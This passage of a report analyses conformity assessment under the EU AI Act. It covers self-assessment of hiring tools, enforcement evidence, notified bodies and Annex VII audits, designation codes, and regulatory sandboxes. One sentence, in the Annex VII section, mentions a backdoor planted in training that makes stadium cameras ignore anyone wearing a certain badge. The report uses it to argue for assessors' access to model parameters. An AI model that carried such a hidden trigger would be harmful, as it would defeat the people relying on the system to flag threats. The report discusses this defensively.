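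One defence of internal control is that providers must monitor their systems after release and authorities can inspect them at any time. This is a good defence if inspections are frequent enough to deter careless assessments. But the provider does the monitoring itself, so it could overlook the same problem twice.

### Evidence from comparable rules

Manufacturers generally assess their own products under the EU's ecodesign and energy labelling rules. The Commission has estimated that 10% to 25% of the products covered do not comply, which reduces the expected energy savings by about a tenth. False or mistaken declarations can therefore be common even where the main requirement, such as a refrigerator's electricity consumption, is much easier to measure than the fairness of a hiring tool. The estimate does not show how much outside assessment would help, because it has no comparison group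 of independently assessed products.

New York City's law on hiring software provides closer evidence. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The employer decides whether its tool falls under the law. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

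This does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law, because the students could not see which of them used a covered tool, or how. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. Nearly all the published audits reported selection rates above the four-fifths ratio that US employers often use as a rule of thumb. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The EU's exemption has a stronger safeguard, because a provider that relies on it must register the system. But a provider that does not think its tool falls under Annex III in the first place does not appear on any list.

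New York City received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025, according to an audit the state comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Outside assessment has its own weaknesses. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to undergo pollution audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its auditor. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met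 the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. The experiment suggests that requiring providers to hire an outside body would not by itself make assessments honest, though it did not test self-assessment.

### How an authority could expose a false declaration

Once a market surveillance authority opens a case, the provider must give it full access under Article 74 to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for its work. The authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has found tests based on the data and documentation insufficient.

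For the CV tool, an authority could run the 600 test CVs through the software and compare the results with those in the file. If the tool passed 75% of qualified applicants in group B but the provider had reported 85%, the authority would have strong evidence that the declaration was false. The check becomes harder if the provider has deleted the ethnic labels, as the rules on sensitive data require. If the provider had reported 75% and justified a threshold of 70%, the authority would have to show that the threshold was inappropriate.

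Under Article 79, an authority that finds a breach must order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. Retraining and retesting a model may take longer, so the provider may have to withdraw the system in the meantime. For purely formal failures, such as a missing declaration or CE mark, the authority sets a deadline and restricts sales only if the provider does not comply.

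An authority first needs a reason to investigate. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain under Article 85, and the authority must take the complaint into account, but it does not have to decide each one. EU whistleblower law also protects employees who report breaches. A rejected applicant is less likely than an employee to notice a problem, because one rejection does not show how the tool treats a group. Napolitano cites Facebook's job advertisements in France, where 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers were women, compared with 6% for mechanics. The non-profit Global Witness discovered this by running advertisements itself and measuring who saw them. Outsiders would find it much harder to run such an experiment on a tool that only an employer can use.

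Unlike applicants, equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation for an Annex III system and ask a market surveillance authority to organise tests if the documents are not enough. Since the 2026 amendment, they have had to request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which can obtain them from the provider. This spares providers duplicate requests but makes equality bodies depend on another authority.

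Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its main duties, including the duty to carry out the conformity assessment, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. Giving authorities false or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

The maximum fine is much less threatening for a small firm, because the lower of the two amounts applies. For a start-up with a turnover of €4 million, it is €120,000, while the lowest estimate for setting up a quality management system was €193,000. At 3% of turnover, a small firm with a turnover under about €6.4 million would be fined less than that estimate even if it were certain to be caught. The greater deterrent for such a firm is the authority's power to take its only product off the market. Authorities must also consider whether the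 provider reported the breach itself, which gives providers some reason to admit errors they discover.

The AI Office has additional powers over the systems it supervises, such as a hiring tool made by the same company as the general-purpose model it is built on. The Office can order the company to explain the system and preserve documents, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. It must also publish its decisions on breaches. If a national authority asks it to examine such a tool, the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

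### Which authorities are ready

Member states had to designate their market surveillance and notifying authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act, nine of the 27 countries had designated both:

| Status | Number | Countries |
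|---|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One designated, or plans announced | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| None designated | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

All 27 member states had named their authorities for fundamental rights. But of the 18 that had not designated both authorities, only Spain had formally appointed a market surveillance authority. In the other 17, an equality body would then have had nobody to ask for a provider's file under the new procedure.

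*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a later count, looks more encouraging. It maps 72 bodies in 30 European countries by 1 September, including 41 market surveillance authorities. Sixty of the 72 entries rest on primary sources such as national laws and decrees. The two counts are hard to compare, though, because the later one includes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein and lists central bodies for Austria and Belgium, neither of which had formally appointed one in June. Neither source covers how many inspectors the authorities have or whether they can test an AI system.

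The Commission can bring an infringement procedure against a member state, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. In October 2026, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its own enforcement. The rules for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, so governments still have a year to appoint and train staff. The Commission justified internal control by promising strong enforcement after release, so in any country without a working authority by then, providers would assess their own systems without that enforcement.

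### The Commission's power to require outside assessment

Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III without proposing a new law. The European Commission's *Article 43* page lists two considerations: how effective internal control has been and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

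The Commission's power to extend outside assessment initially lasts until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. That leaves about 20 months of experience with hiring tools before the first renewal. Evidence of how well self-assessment works may be scarce, since authorities mostly investigate systems already under suspicion. The Commission could estimate how many declarations were false if authorities examined a random sample, but the Act does not require this.

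Assessment bodies have little reason to hire specialists in recruitment software while the law gives them no work in that field, and this lack of specialists is in turn a reason not to change the law. As a first step, the Commission could require only regular outside audits of quality management systems. This would answer the criticism by Jacobs and colleagues that Annex VI is a one-off check, and would need fewer assessors than examining every tool in full.

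## Assessment by an outside body

Notified bodies assess biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Providers of biometric systems will eventually be able to avoid this assessment by following harmonised standards, but the standards they need do not exist yet.

### When a biometric system needs a notified body

Point 1 of Annex III covers three uses of biometrics. Remote biometric identification recognises people without their active involvement, for example with cameras used to spot banned supporters at a stadium gate. Biometric categorisation sorts people by protected characteristics, such as sex, inferred from their bodies. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions, for example from a caller's voice. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face is not covered, because it only confirms that a person is who they claim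 to be.

Under Article 43(1), which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act website, a provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. It loses this choice in four situations:

- There are no harmonised standards and no common specifications.
- The provider has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it.
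- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has cited a standard with a restriction. The notified body then assesses only the restricted part.

At present, every provider of a biometric system needs a notified body, because the only cited standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system in Article 17, while Article 43(1) concerns the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. This includes a provider of biometric stadium cameras, even if it follows EN 18286 in full.

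The position will be less clear when the Commission cites the next standard. Article 43(3) requires manufacturers who want to avoid a notified body to apply standards "covering all requirements", but Article 43(1) does not use these words. Once the Commission has cited the risk management standard, a camera provider could argue that it needs to apply only that one. This argument is weak because no outside body would then assess the questions of accuracy and bias that the standard does not settle. The better reading is that a provider may use internal control only if standards or common specifications cover all the requirements and it has applied them.

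On that reading, some providers may wait much longer than others. The draft standard on accuracy covers only image analysis, so it could help the provider of stadium cameras but not a company that detects anger in callers' voices. Because several standards may not be ready in time, any provider that plans to release a biometric system in December 2027 should expect to need a notified body.

### Police, migration and asylum systems

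The provider can normally choose any notified body. However, if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For police, immigration and asylum systems, Article 74(8) gives this role to the data protection authority or to another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor has this role.

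Article 43 gives no reason for this exception, but the confidentiality rules in Article 78 suggest one. When a police or migration authority develops its own system, the technical file must stay on the authority's premises, and only security-cleared staff of the market surveillance authority may see it. An assessor of a police face-recognition system learns when the system fails and which disguises defeat it, and a government may not want a private company to hold that information. The exception also prevents the provider from choosing a lenient assessor.

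The drawback is that the same authority enforces the law after release, so if a system it certified turns out to misidentify people, it has to question its own certificate. It also needs engineers who can test such a system, but data protection authorities mainly employ lawyers and inspectors.

The exception applies only to biometric systems. Software that evaluates the reliability of evidence in a criminal case falls under point 6 of Annex III, and software that helps to examine asylum applications falls under point 7, so the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

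### The procedure in Annex VII

Annex VII combines an audit of the company with an examination of the system. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it largely mirrors module H1, a variant of module H in which the notified body also examines the product's design. For the stadium cameras, it would work like this:

1. The provider applies to a notified body. It submits the technical file, the quality management documents and a list of the AI systems they cover, and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another body.
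2. The notified body audits the quality management system against Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision. The provider can use EN 18286 here. It must report any later changes, and the body decides whether they require a reassessment.
3. The body examines the technical file. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
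4. The body can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. As a last resort, the body can demand access to the model, including the relevant parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training. It must give reasons and must first have exhausted all other reasonable means of checking. The laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.
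6. The body issues a certificate or refuses it with detailed reasons. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a product, and the body can renew it after a reassessment.
7. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The refusal must explain what was wrong with the data.
8. After issuing the certificate, the body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again. The provider must give it access to the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems. If the system no longer complies and the provider does not correct it in time, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

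The power to demand more tests is most useful when a problem is not visible in an average. Suppose the provider reports that its cameras wrongly flag 0.1% of visitors, which means 50 false alarms in a crowd of 50,000. If 20 banned supporters turn up and the cameras find 18 of them, only 18 of the 68 alarms, or 26%, are correct. Now suppose that one ethnic group makes up a tenth of the crowd but accounts for 20 of the 50 false alarms. Its members are wrongly flagged at a rate of 0.4%, six times the rate of about 0.07% for everyone else.

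A provider that had tested with images of only 500 people from this group would have had about a one in seven chance of seeing no false alarms. A notified body could insist on a larger sample. But without a legal limit on the gap in false alarm rates between groups, two bodies could reach opposite decisions about the same cameras.

The draft standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, should reduce such differences. VDE expects it to specify the evidence needed for each requirement and to include report templates and guidance on audit depth and sampling. However, a common procedure does not by itself set a common limit on errors.

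A notified body's access to test data may conflict with the rules on bias testing. Annex VII gives the body full access to the testing data, but Article 4a bars other parties from accessing the ethnic labels used to detect bias. The legislature is very unlikely to have meant to hide these labels from the assessor, since they reveal differences between groups, but the text contains no express exception for notified bodies. A cautious provider could run the body's tests on its own computers and show the body only the results for each group, but the body would then have to trust the provider's labels.

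A notified body can count false alarms without the model's parameters by feeding images to the system and recording the results. The parameters could help it look for hidden flaws, such as a backdoor planted in training that makes the cameras ignore anyone wearing a certain badge. Ordinary tests would probably never include that badge. A provider that uses another company's model through an online service does not have the parameters to hand over. It should therefore settle the notified body's access in its agreement with the model's developer, because the body cannot issue a certificate if it cannot verify compliance.

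A provider that fails with one notified body can still apply to another. Article 45 requires bodies to inform each other of certificates they have refused, so the second body should know about the first refusal. But the article does not mention applications that a provider withdraws before the decision. Under medical device law, a manufacturer must declare earlier withdrawals, and the notified body must report them to the others. Without such a rule, a provider of stadium cameras that expects a refusal can withdraw and apply elsewhere, and the next body may not learn of the first application.

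### AI in a medical device

Software that examines photographs of moles and tells a doctor whether melanoma is likely belongs at least to class IIa under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, because it informs a diagnosis. A notified body therefore has to assess it, and this requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act.

Article 43(3) avoids a second assessment. The manufacturer follows the procedure in medical device law, and its notified body checks the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act as part of that procedure. The body would already ask for clinical evidence that the software detects melanoma. The Act also requires it to consider, for example, whether the training photographs included enough patients with dark skin and whether doctors can recognise and override a wrong result. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, calls this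 an integrated procedure and notes that official guidance on medical devices and the AI Act confirms it.

In 2026 the legislature changed what this assessment covers. The 2024 text let notified bodies access data and models and run their own tests, but it did not add an audit of the quality management system where product law had none. Jacobs and colleagues found that several procedures in product law, including modules B, C, F and G, have no such audit. In their view, examining only the product is inconclusive for systems that keep learning or are opaque, because much depends on how the company handles unexpected behaviour.

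In 2025 the Commission proposed to add the missing audit but to remove the provisions on data access and testing, which would have created a new gap. BSI (2026), which runs a notified body for medical devices in the Netherlands, warned that bias and gaps in the data could then go undetected. BSI would earn money from such testing, but Jacobs and colleagues made the same criticism of assessing only the organisation.

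The European Parliament and Council kept the data access and testing and added the audit, with periodic checks afterwards. The final version is stricter than both the 2024 law and the Commission's proposal. The change makes little difference to the melanoma software, because medical device law already requires regular audits for most devices of this kind. It matters more for products that a notified body examines only once, as a prototype.

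Whether outside assessment is required still depends on how product law classifies the product. Jacobs and colleagues point out that most custom-made medical devices need no notified body, even if they belong to a class that normally requires one. AI used as a safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, so neither outside assessment nor the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction. The gap is probably small for now, because a custom-made device must be made for a particular patient on prescription, which excludes software sold to many hospitals. It could grow if companies start to build AI for individual patients.

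### Products whose makers can assess themselves

Some product laws, such as those on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the maker of a toy with high-risk AI can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If a ride-on toy car used AI to brake before obstacles, following the toy standards alone would not be enough.

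The 2026 amendment makes this rule harder to interpret. It adds that if product law does not require an outside assessment, manufacturers do not have to choose one "only because" their product contains a high-risk AI system. The maker of the toy car could argue that it followed all the toy standards and that only the missing AI standards force it to use a notified body, which the new sentence seems to forbid.

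But the amendment also kept the condition that standards must cover all the AI requirements, and under the argument that condition would have no effect. A recital supports the stricter reading, since it describes manufacturers as relying on harmonised standards to comply with both product law and the AI Act. On that reading, the new sentence means that a manufacturer that has applied both sets of standards keeps the option even though its product contains AI. If the AI standards are incomplete when the rules for products start to apply on 2 August 2028, the toy maker will need a notified body.

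### Machinery's own regime

Machinery is now in Section B, so machinery manufacturers will follow the assessment procedure in the Machinery Regulation. That regulation already requires outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and for machines that contain them. An example might be a saw that learns to recognise hands and stops the blade when it detects one. Jacobs and colleagues note that this wording does not cover all AI. It is unclear whether the wording covers a saw whose model learned to recognise hands in the factory and does not change after sale.

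The Commission must add AI requirements to the regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. The list does not include Article 43 or Annex VII. A notified body that assesses the saw will therefore not automatically have the right to examine the training images or the model, as it would for a medical device. The Commission must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, but it has no express instruction to give the notified body this right.

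Until AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers that use the AI Act's standards get a presumption of conformity with the new machinery requirements. In its position paper on the amendment, BSI opposed moving any product law out of Section A, arguing that this would reduce the role of notified bodies and fragment the rules. BSI has a commercial interest in that role, but the missing data access shows that its concern had some basis.

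### How a company becomes a notified body

A testing or certification company applies to the notifying authority in the country where it is based. Under Article 31, it must be independent of the providers it assesses, of their competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in developing, selling or using such systems, and it may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It also needs liability insurance, adequate cybersecurity and permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements.

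An assessment body usually proves its competence through accreditation, in which a national accreditation body checks it against an international standard. For assessments under Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products. Jacobs and colleagues consider this a good choice because such organisations can judge both the technology and the company behind it.

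If the notifying authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. Germany planned to use the authorities that already supervise notified bodies for each type of product, according to *Notification*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. The Bundesnetzagentur itself, for example, would deal with AI in radio equipment.

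Each designation covers only certain types of AI, which the authority identifies with codes from the new Annex XIV:

| Code | What the notified body may assess |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in products under the 11 laws in Section A, with one code for each law |
| AIB 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
| AIB 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
| AIB 0203 | Emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, and search and optimisation |
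| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning that processes structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video, or that learns from its environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

AIP and AIB codes identify the product or use, and AIH codes identify the technology. A body that wants to assess the melanoma software would need AIP 0111 for medical devices and AIH 0204 for images. AIP numbering starts at 0102 because 0101 would have been the code for machinery.

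The code for agentic AI is difficult to apply because it covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", but most current agents run on general-purpose models, which already have the code AIH 0301. An assessor would be wise to hold both codes when assessing, for example, an agent that reads patients' records and adjusts their insulin.

### The deadline for existing bodies

Many companies already assess medical devices, lifts or toys as notified bodies. The 2026 amendment lets these companies assess such products against the AI requirements before getting a designation under the AI Act, if their existing designation included checks of independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence. They must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

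BSI accepts that medical device bodies have already shown independence and integrity, but it questions how the condition on competence can work. The authorities that designated these bodies checked whether their staff understood medical devices, not machine learning. A strict reading of the condition would exclude many of the bodies that the legislature wanted to use, while a loose reading would let a body with no AI specialists certify the melanoma software.

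The dates do not fit together well either. A recital limits the temporary power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply. The article sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power. Its wording would let a body that applies in January 2028 keep the power while the authority examines its application. This reading is more sensible, and a recital cannot override an article.

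The amendment also introduced a single application for bodies that seek designation under both the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law provides for such a procedure. The authorities then carry out one joint examination, and a body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. BSI pointed out that the Medical Devices Regulation did not provide for this procedure, so the medical device sector, which perhaps needs the simplification most, may have to wait for a change in its own law.

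### How many assessors there will be

The European Commission's *Article 35* page shows that the Commission must publish a list of notified bodies and the activities each is designated for. That list is likely to be very short for now, because the codes that every notification must use became law only on 27 July 2026, and most countries had not designated both of their authorities by June. After the political agreement on the amendment, Team-NB expected that designation procedures might be able to start in early 2027.

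In an October 2025 paper for the Commission, Team-NB (2025) also blamed high assessment costs on frequent changes in the rules and their interpretation, since manufacturers arrive with very different levels of preparation. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported the association's warning that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Its members would benefit from easier designation, but the history of medical device law supports the warning. Bodies could apply for designation under the 2017 regulation from November of that year. The first was designated in January 2019, and only about 20 had been designated when the main rules took effect in May 2021. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates.

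Providers of biometric systems face the tightest schedule. Their rules apply from 2 December 2027, eight months before those for products, and the temporary power of existing bodies does not cover biometric systems. If designation took 14 months, as the first one did for medical devices, a body that applied in February 2027 could start work in April 2028. A provider of stadium cameras could not lawfully release a new system between December 2027 and April 2028, because nobody could issue the certificate it needed. If it released the cameras in November 2027, it could use the grace period. The shortage gives providers another reason to release biometric systems before anyone outside the company has checked them.

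### When the provider chooses and pays its assessor

A provider can take its later products, and the fees for assessing them, to another notified body. This gives notified bodies a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness.

The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. It had chosen the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the unauthorised material beforehand. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, more than 300,000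 women around the world had received PIP implants.

In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a German patient's case against TÜV Rheinland. It held that, under the medical device law of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records. They did have to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left liability towards patients largely to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim. In a separate case in 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

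The PIP case shows that an assessor who examines documents and announces visits can miss a deliberate fraud for years. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and the case does not prove that TÜV Rheinland overlooked anything to keep a customer. The pollution experiment in Gujarat is better evidence about financial incentives, because auditors there reported more honestly when the plants no longer chose and paid them.

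The EU responded to PIP by changing how notified bodies work. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits at least every three years and introduced joint checks of the bodies by national and EU experts. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made yearly audits compulsory, as well as an unannounced audit at least every five years. The same lead auditor generally may not attend a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row. These reforms make it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for an inspection or become too close to an auditor, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

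All these rules apply to the melanoma software, which is assessed under medical device law, but not to the stadium cameras. For the cameras, Annex VII requires only "periodic" audits, with no minimum frequency, unannounced visits or change of auditor. A provider could do what PIP did, submitting one model for assessment and installing a cheaper one at the stadiums. A notified body could detect this by obtaining the cameras' software from a football club without warning and repeating its tests. This would be much easier than a surprise factory visit, and Annex VII allows additional tests during audits but doesn't require them.

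There are reasons to let providers choose. A company that makes voice analysis software needs an assessor who understands audio, and competition between bodies can shorten waiting times. Assigning assessors at random would also be impractical while there are so few of them. None of this requires the provider to choose freely, however, because an authority could assign a body once several held the right codes.

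### Assessments for which the AI Office is responsible

The 2026 amendment introduced something close to this for a small group of systems. Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for the outside assessment of high-risk systems that it supervises. An example would be software that recognises emotions in video calls, made by the same company as its underlying general-purpose model. Hiring tools do not qualify, because they need no outside assessment. AI in Annex I products is also excluded when the AI Office is responsible because the same company made both the system and the model, so the rule mainly concerns biometric systems.

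The Commission must entrust testing of the software to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The AI Office will not normally do the testing itself. If the body performs badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

This arrangement removes one of the two sources of pressure on the assessor. A notified body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission, not the provider, although the provider still funds the work. The Gujarat experiment removed both sources of pressure.

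BSI asked whether notified bodies would do a full assessment under the proposal or only certain tests, how the Commission would choose them, and what legal effect a positive result would have. The final text partly answers these questions, since it states that the assessments verify whether a system complies and may enter the market. It also requires the Commission to use notified bodies, which the proposal only allowed. But it contains no criteria for choosing between them, and protection against a lenient assessor depends on how the Commission chooses.

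The new rule also overlaps with the special procedure for the police. If a company sells the police a face-recognition system built on its own general-purpose model, Article 43(1) names the market surveillance authority as the notified body, while Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible and requires the Commission to use a notified body. Article 75 excludes certain systems that police authorities provide themselves, but it is unclear whether it also excludes those they buy. The Commission could comply with both articles and keep the police file away from private assessors by treating the national market surveillance authority as the notified body for that task.

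## Regulatory sandboxes: supervised development before release

In a regulatory sandbox, a provider can get an authority's opinion of its system while there is still time to change the design. A provider that assesses its own system may not otherwise get one before release. For example, the provider of a CV-screening tool could ask whether passing 80% of qualified applicants is good enough, or whether its test CVs represent the people who will apply.

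A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement between a provider and an authority, unlike a software sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment where a program can run without affecting anything else. The CV tool can stay on the provider's ordinary computers throughout. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a sandbox can be physical, digital or both, and can cover physical products as well as software. The AI Act requires a technically isolated environment only when a participant reuses personal data under Article 59.

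### From an option to a duty

Regulatory sandboxes come from financial regulation. In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began letting firms test new financial products on a limited number of customers under its supervision. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act allowed but did not require member states to set up similar schemes for AI, and it gave participants no protection from fines. The Council wanted to keep sandboxes optional, but the Parliament wanted at least one in every country, and the 2024 law required this by 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment moved the deadline to 2 August 2027.

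Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, member states can set up a joint sandbox or take part in an existing one instead of building their own, as long as each participating country gets equivalent coverage. Regions and cities can open additional sandboxes, and the European Data Protection Supervisor can run one for EU institutions.

The extra year was probably unavoidable. Marcelin, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament, cites a count from August 2025 by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. Only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would and 16 had not communicated any plans. (These figures add up to 26, so one country is missing.)

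The new deadline still leaves little time for providers of hiring tools, because the high-risk rules apply to those tools from 2 December 2027. An authority has up to three months to decide on an application, so a provider that applies to a sandbox opening on the last permitted day may not get an answer until 2 November. It would then have one month to agree a plan, do the work and leave the sandbox. Most providers of hiring tools will therefore get no help before the rules apply unless their country opens a sandbox early. Manufacturers of AI in regulated products have a full year between the sandbox deadline and the date the rules apply to them.

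### Applying for a place

Article 58 leaves the details of the sandboxes to the Commission, which published a draft on 2 December 2025. *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, lists the final version as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, dated 10 November 2026 and published in the Official Journal the next day. Under the draft, the regulation would enter into force on the twentieth day after publication. If the final text kept that rule, the date would be 1 December 2026.

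The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) allows any public or private provider to apply to a sandbox, alone or with a partner such as an employer that wants to use the system. The system must not be on the market yet, unless the provider is planning a substantial modification. A company that already sells a CV tool could therefore apply before replacing its language model.

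The authority then compares applications on at least five points: whether the project raises a real regulatory difficulty, how much the authority and the sector could learn from it, its benefit to the public, its maturity and economic viability, and how innovative the system is. A CV tool similar to many others would do badly on the last point. But the final recitals also count new ways of complying with the law or protecting fundamental rights as innovation, so an ordinary tool with an original method of testing for bias could still do well on it.

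artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* sets out the amended rules on access. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) take part free of charge, except that the authority can recover exceptional costs, and the draft also gave them priority. An applicant that the authority rejects can appeal.

### The plan and the supervised work

Once a provider is accepted, it agrees a sandbox plan with the authority. Under the draft, the plan states the legal requirements to examine, the objectives, an end date, any safeguards and incident procedures needed to address the risks, and whether the work involves personal data. For the CV tool, the plan might cover only Articles 10 and 15 and run for six months, during which the provider tests the tool on 600 CVs and then retrains it. If the provider also wants to try the tool on real applicants, the sandbox plan must include the separate real-world testing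 plan.

The provider does the development and testing. The authority explains what it expects, helps identify risks and checks whether the countermeasures work. When a project involves personal data, the data protection authority must also take part. The draft let the supervising authority ask for further information at any time and required it to keep secure records of the project. Both sides can agree to extend the project, but the draft required them to do so at least 30 days before it was due to end.

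Participants must reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that comes to light. If, for example, the CV tool rejects almost everyone who has taken a career break and retraining does not help, the authority can suspend the tests or the provider's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must tell the AI Office. The draft added two grounds for suspension: a breach of the plan and a reasoned request from the participant.

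### The exit report and the written proof

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, their results and the lessons learned. If the provider asks, the authority also issues written proof of the activities completed successfully. The draft required the written proof to state the types of activity, the legal requirements the authority evaluated and whether the project was completed. The exit report had to add the main regulatory questions and how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents, and practices others could copy. The authority had two months to deliver the report.

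The draft did not expressly list test figures among the report's contents. Article 57 requires the report to cover "results", but an authority could arguably satisfy this by writing only that the provider tested for bias and improved the tool. A provider that wants to rely on the report later should ask the authority to record the version it tested, the sample, the threshold and the pass rate for each group. Without these details, nobody will be able to tell whether the report still applies after an update.

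Providers can use both documents to show that they comply. Under Article 57(7), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take them "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". This could save work for a biometric system, because a notified body has less reason to order a test of stadium cameras if an authority has already supervised the same test on a large enough sample.

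A provider of hiring software gains less, because no notified body assesses its tool, so there is no outside assessment to speed up. The provider can put the report in its technical file and use it in its own assessment, but the report will matter mainly if a market surveillance authority investigates the tool after release.

It is also unclear what "positively" means when an exit report contains bad findings. A report that records an unsolved gap between two groups can hardly count in the tool's favour. The sensible reading is that assessors must give credit for the work the report documents but can still act on the problems it describes.

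Neither document certifies the system. According to the final recitals, leaving a sandbox is not approval for release and gives no presumption of conformity. The provider of the CV tool still has to carry out the whole conformity assessment itself.

### Protection from fines

Authorities may not fine sandbox participants for infringing the AI Act if they keep to the plan and the conditions of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. A provider that leaves out the data protection authority still risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

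The protection from fines is less useful during development than it seems, because the Act hardly applies to systems in the laboratory and providers have few duties to breach. It matters more if the provider tests the tool on real people, and it would matter most after release. Suppose the authority advised that an 80% pass rate was adequate, and two years later another authority decides that it was not. Article 57(12) does not specify whether the protection still applies. The paragraph begins with providers "participating" in a sandbox, which suggests that it covers only what happens there. But one aim of sandboxes is legal certainty, and guidance is of little use if a provider can be fined for relying on it. A court might well accept this argument for the exact points on which the authority advised, though relying on that would be risky.

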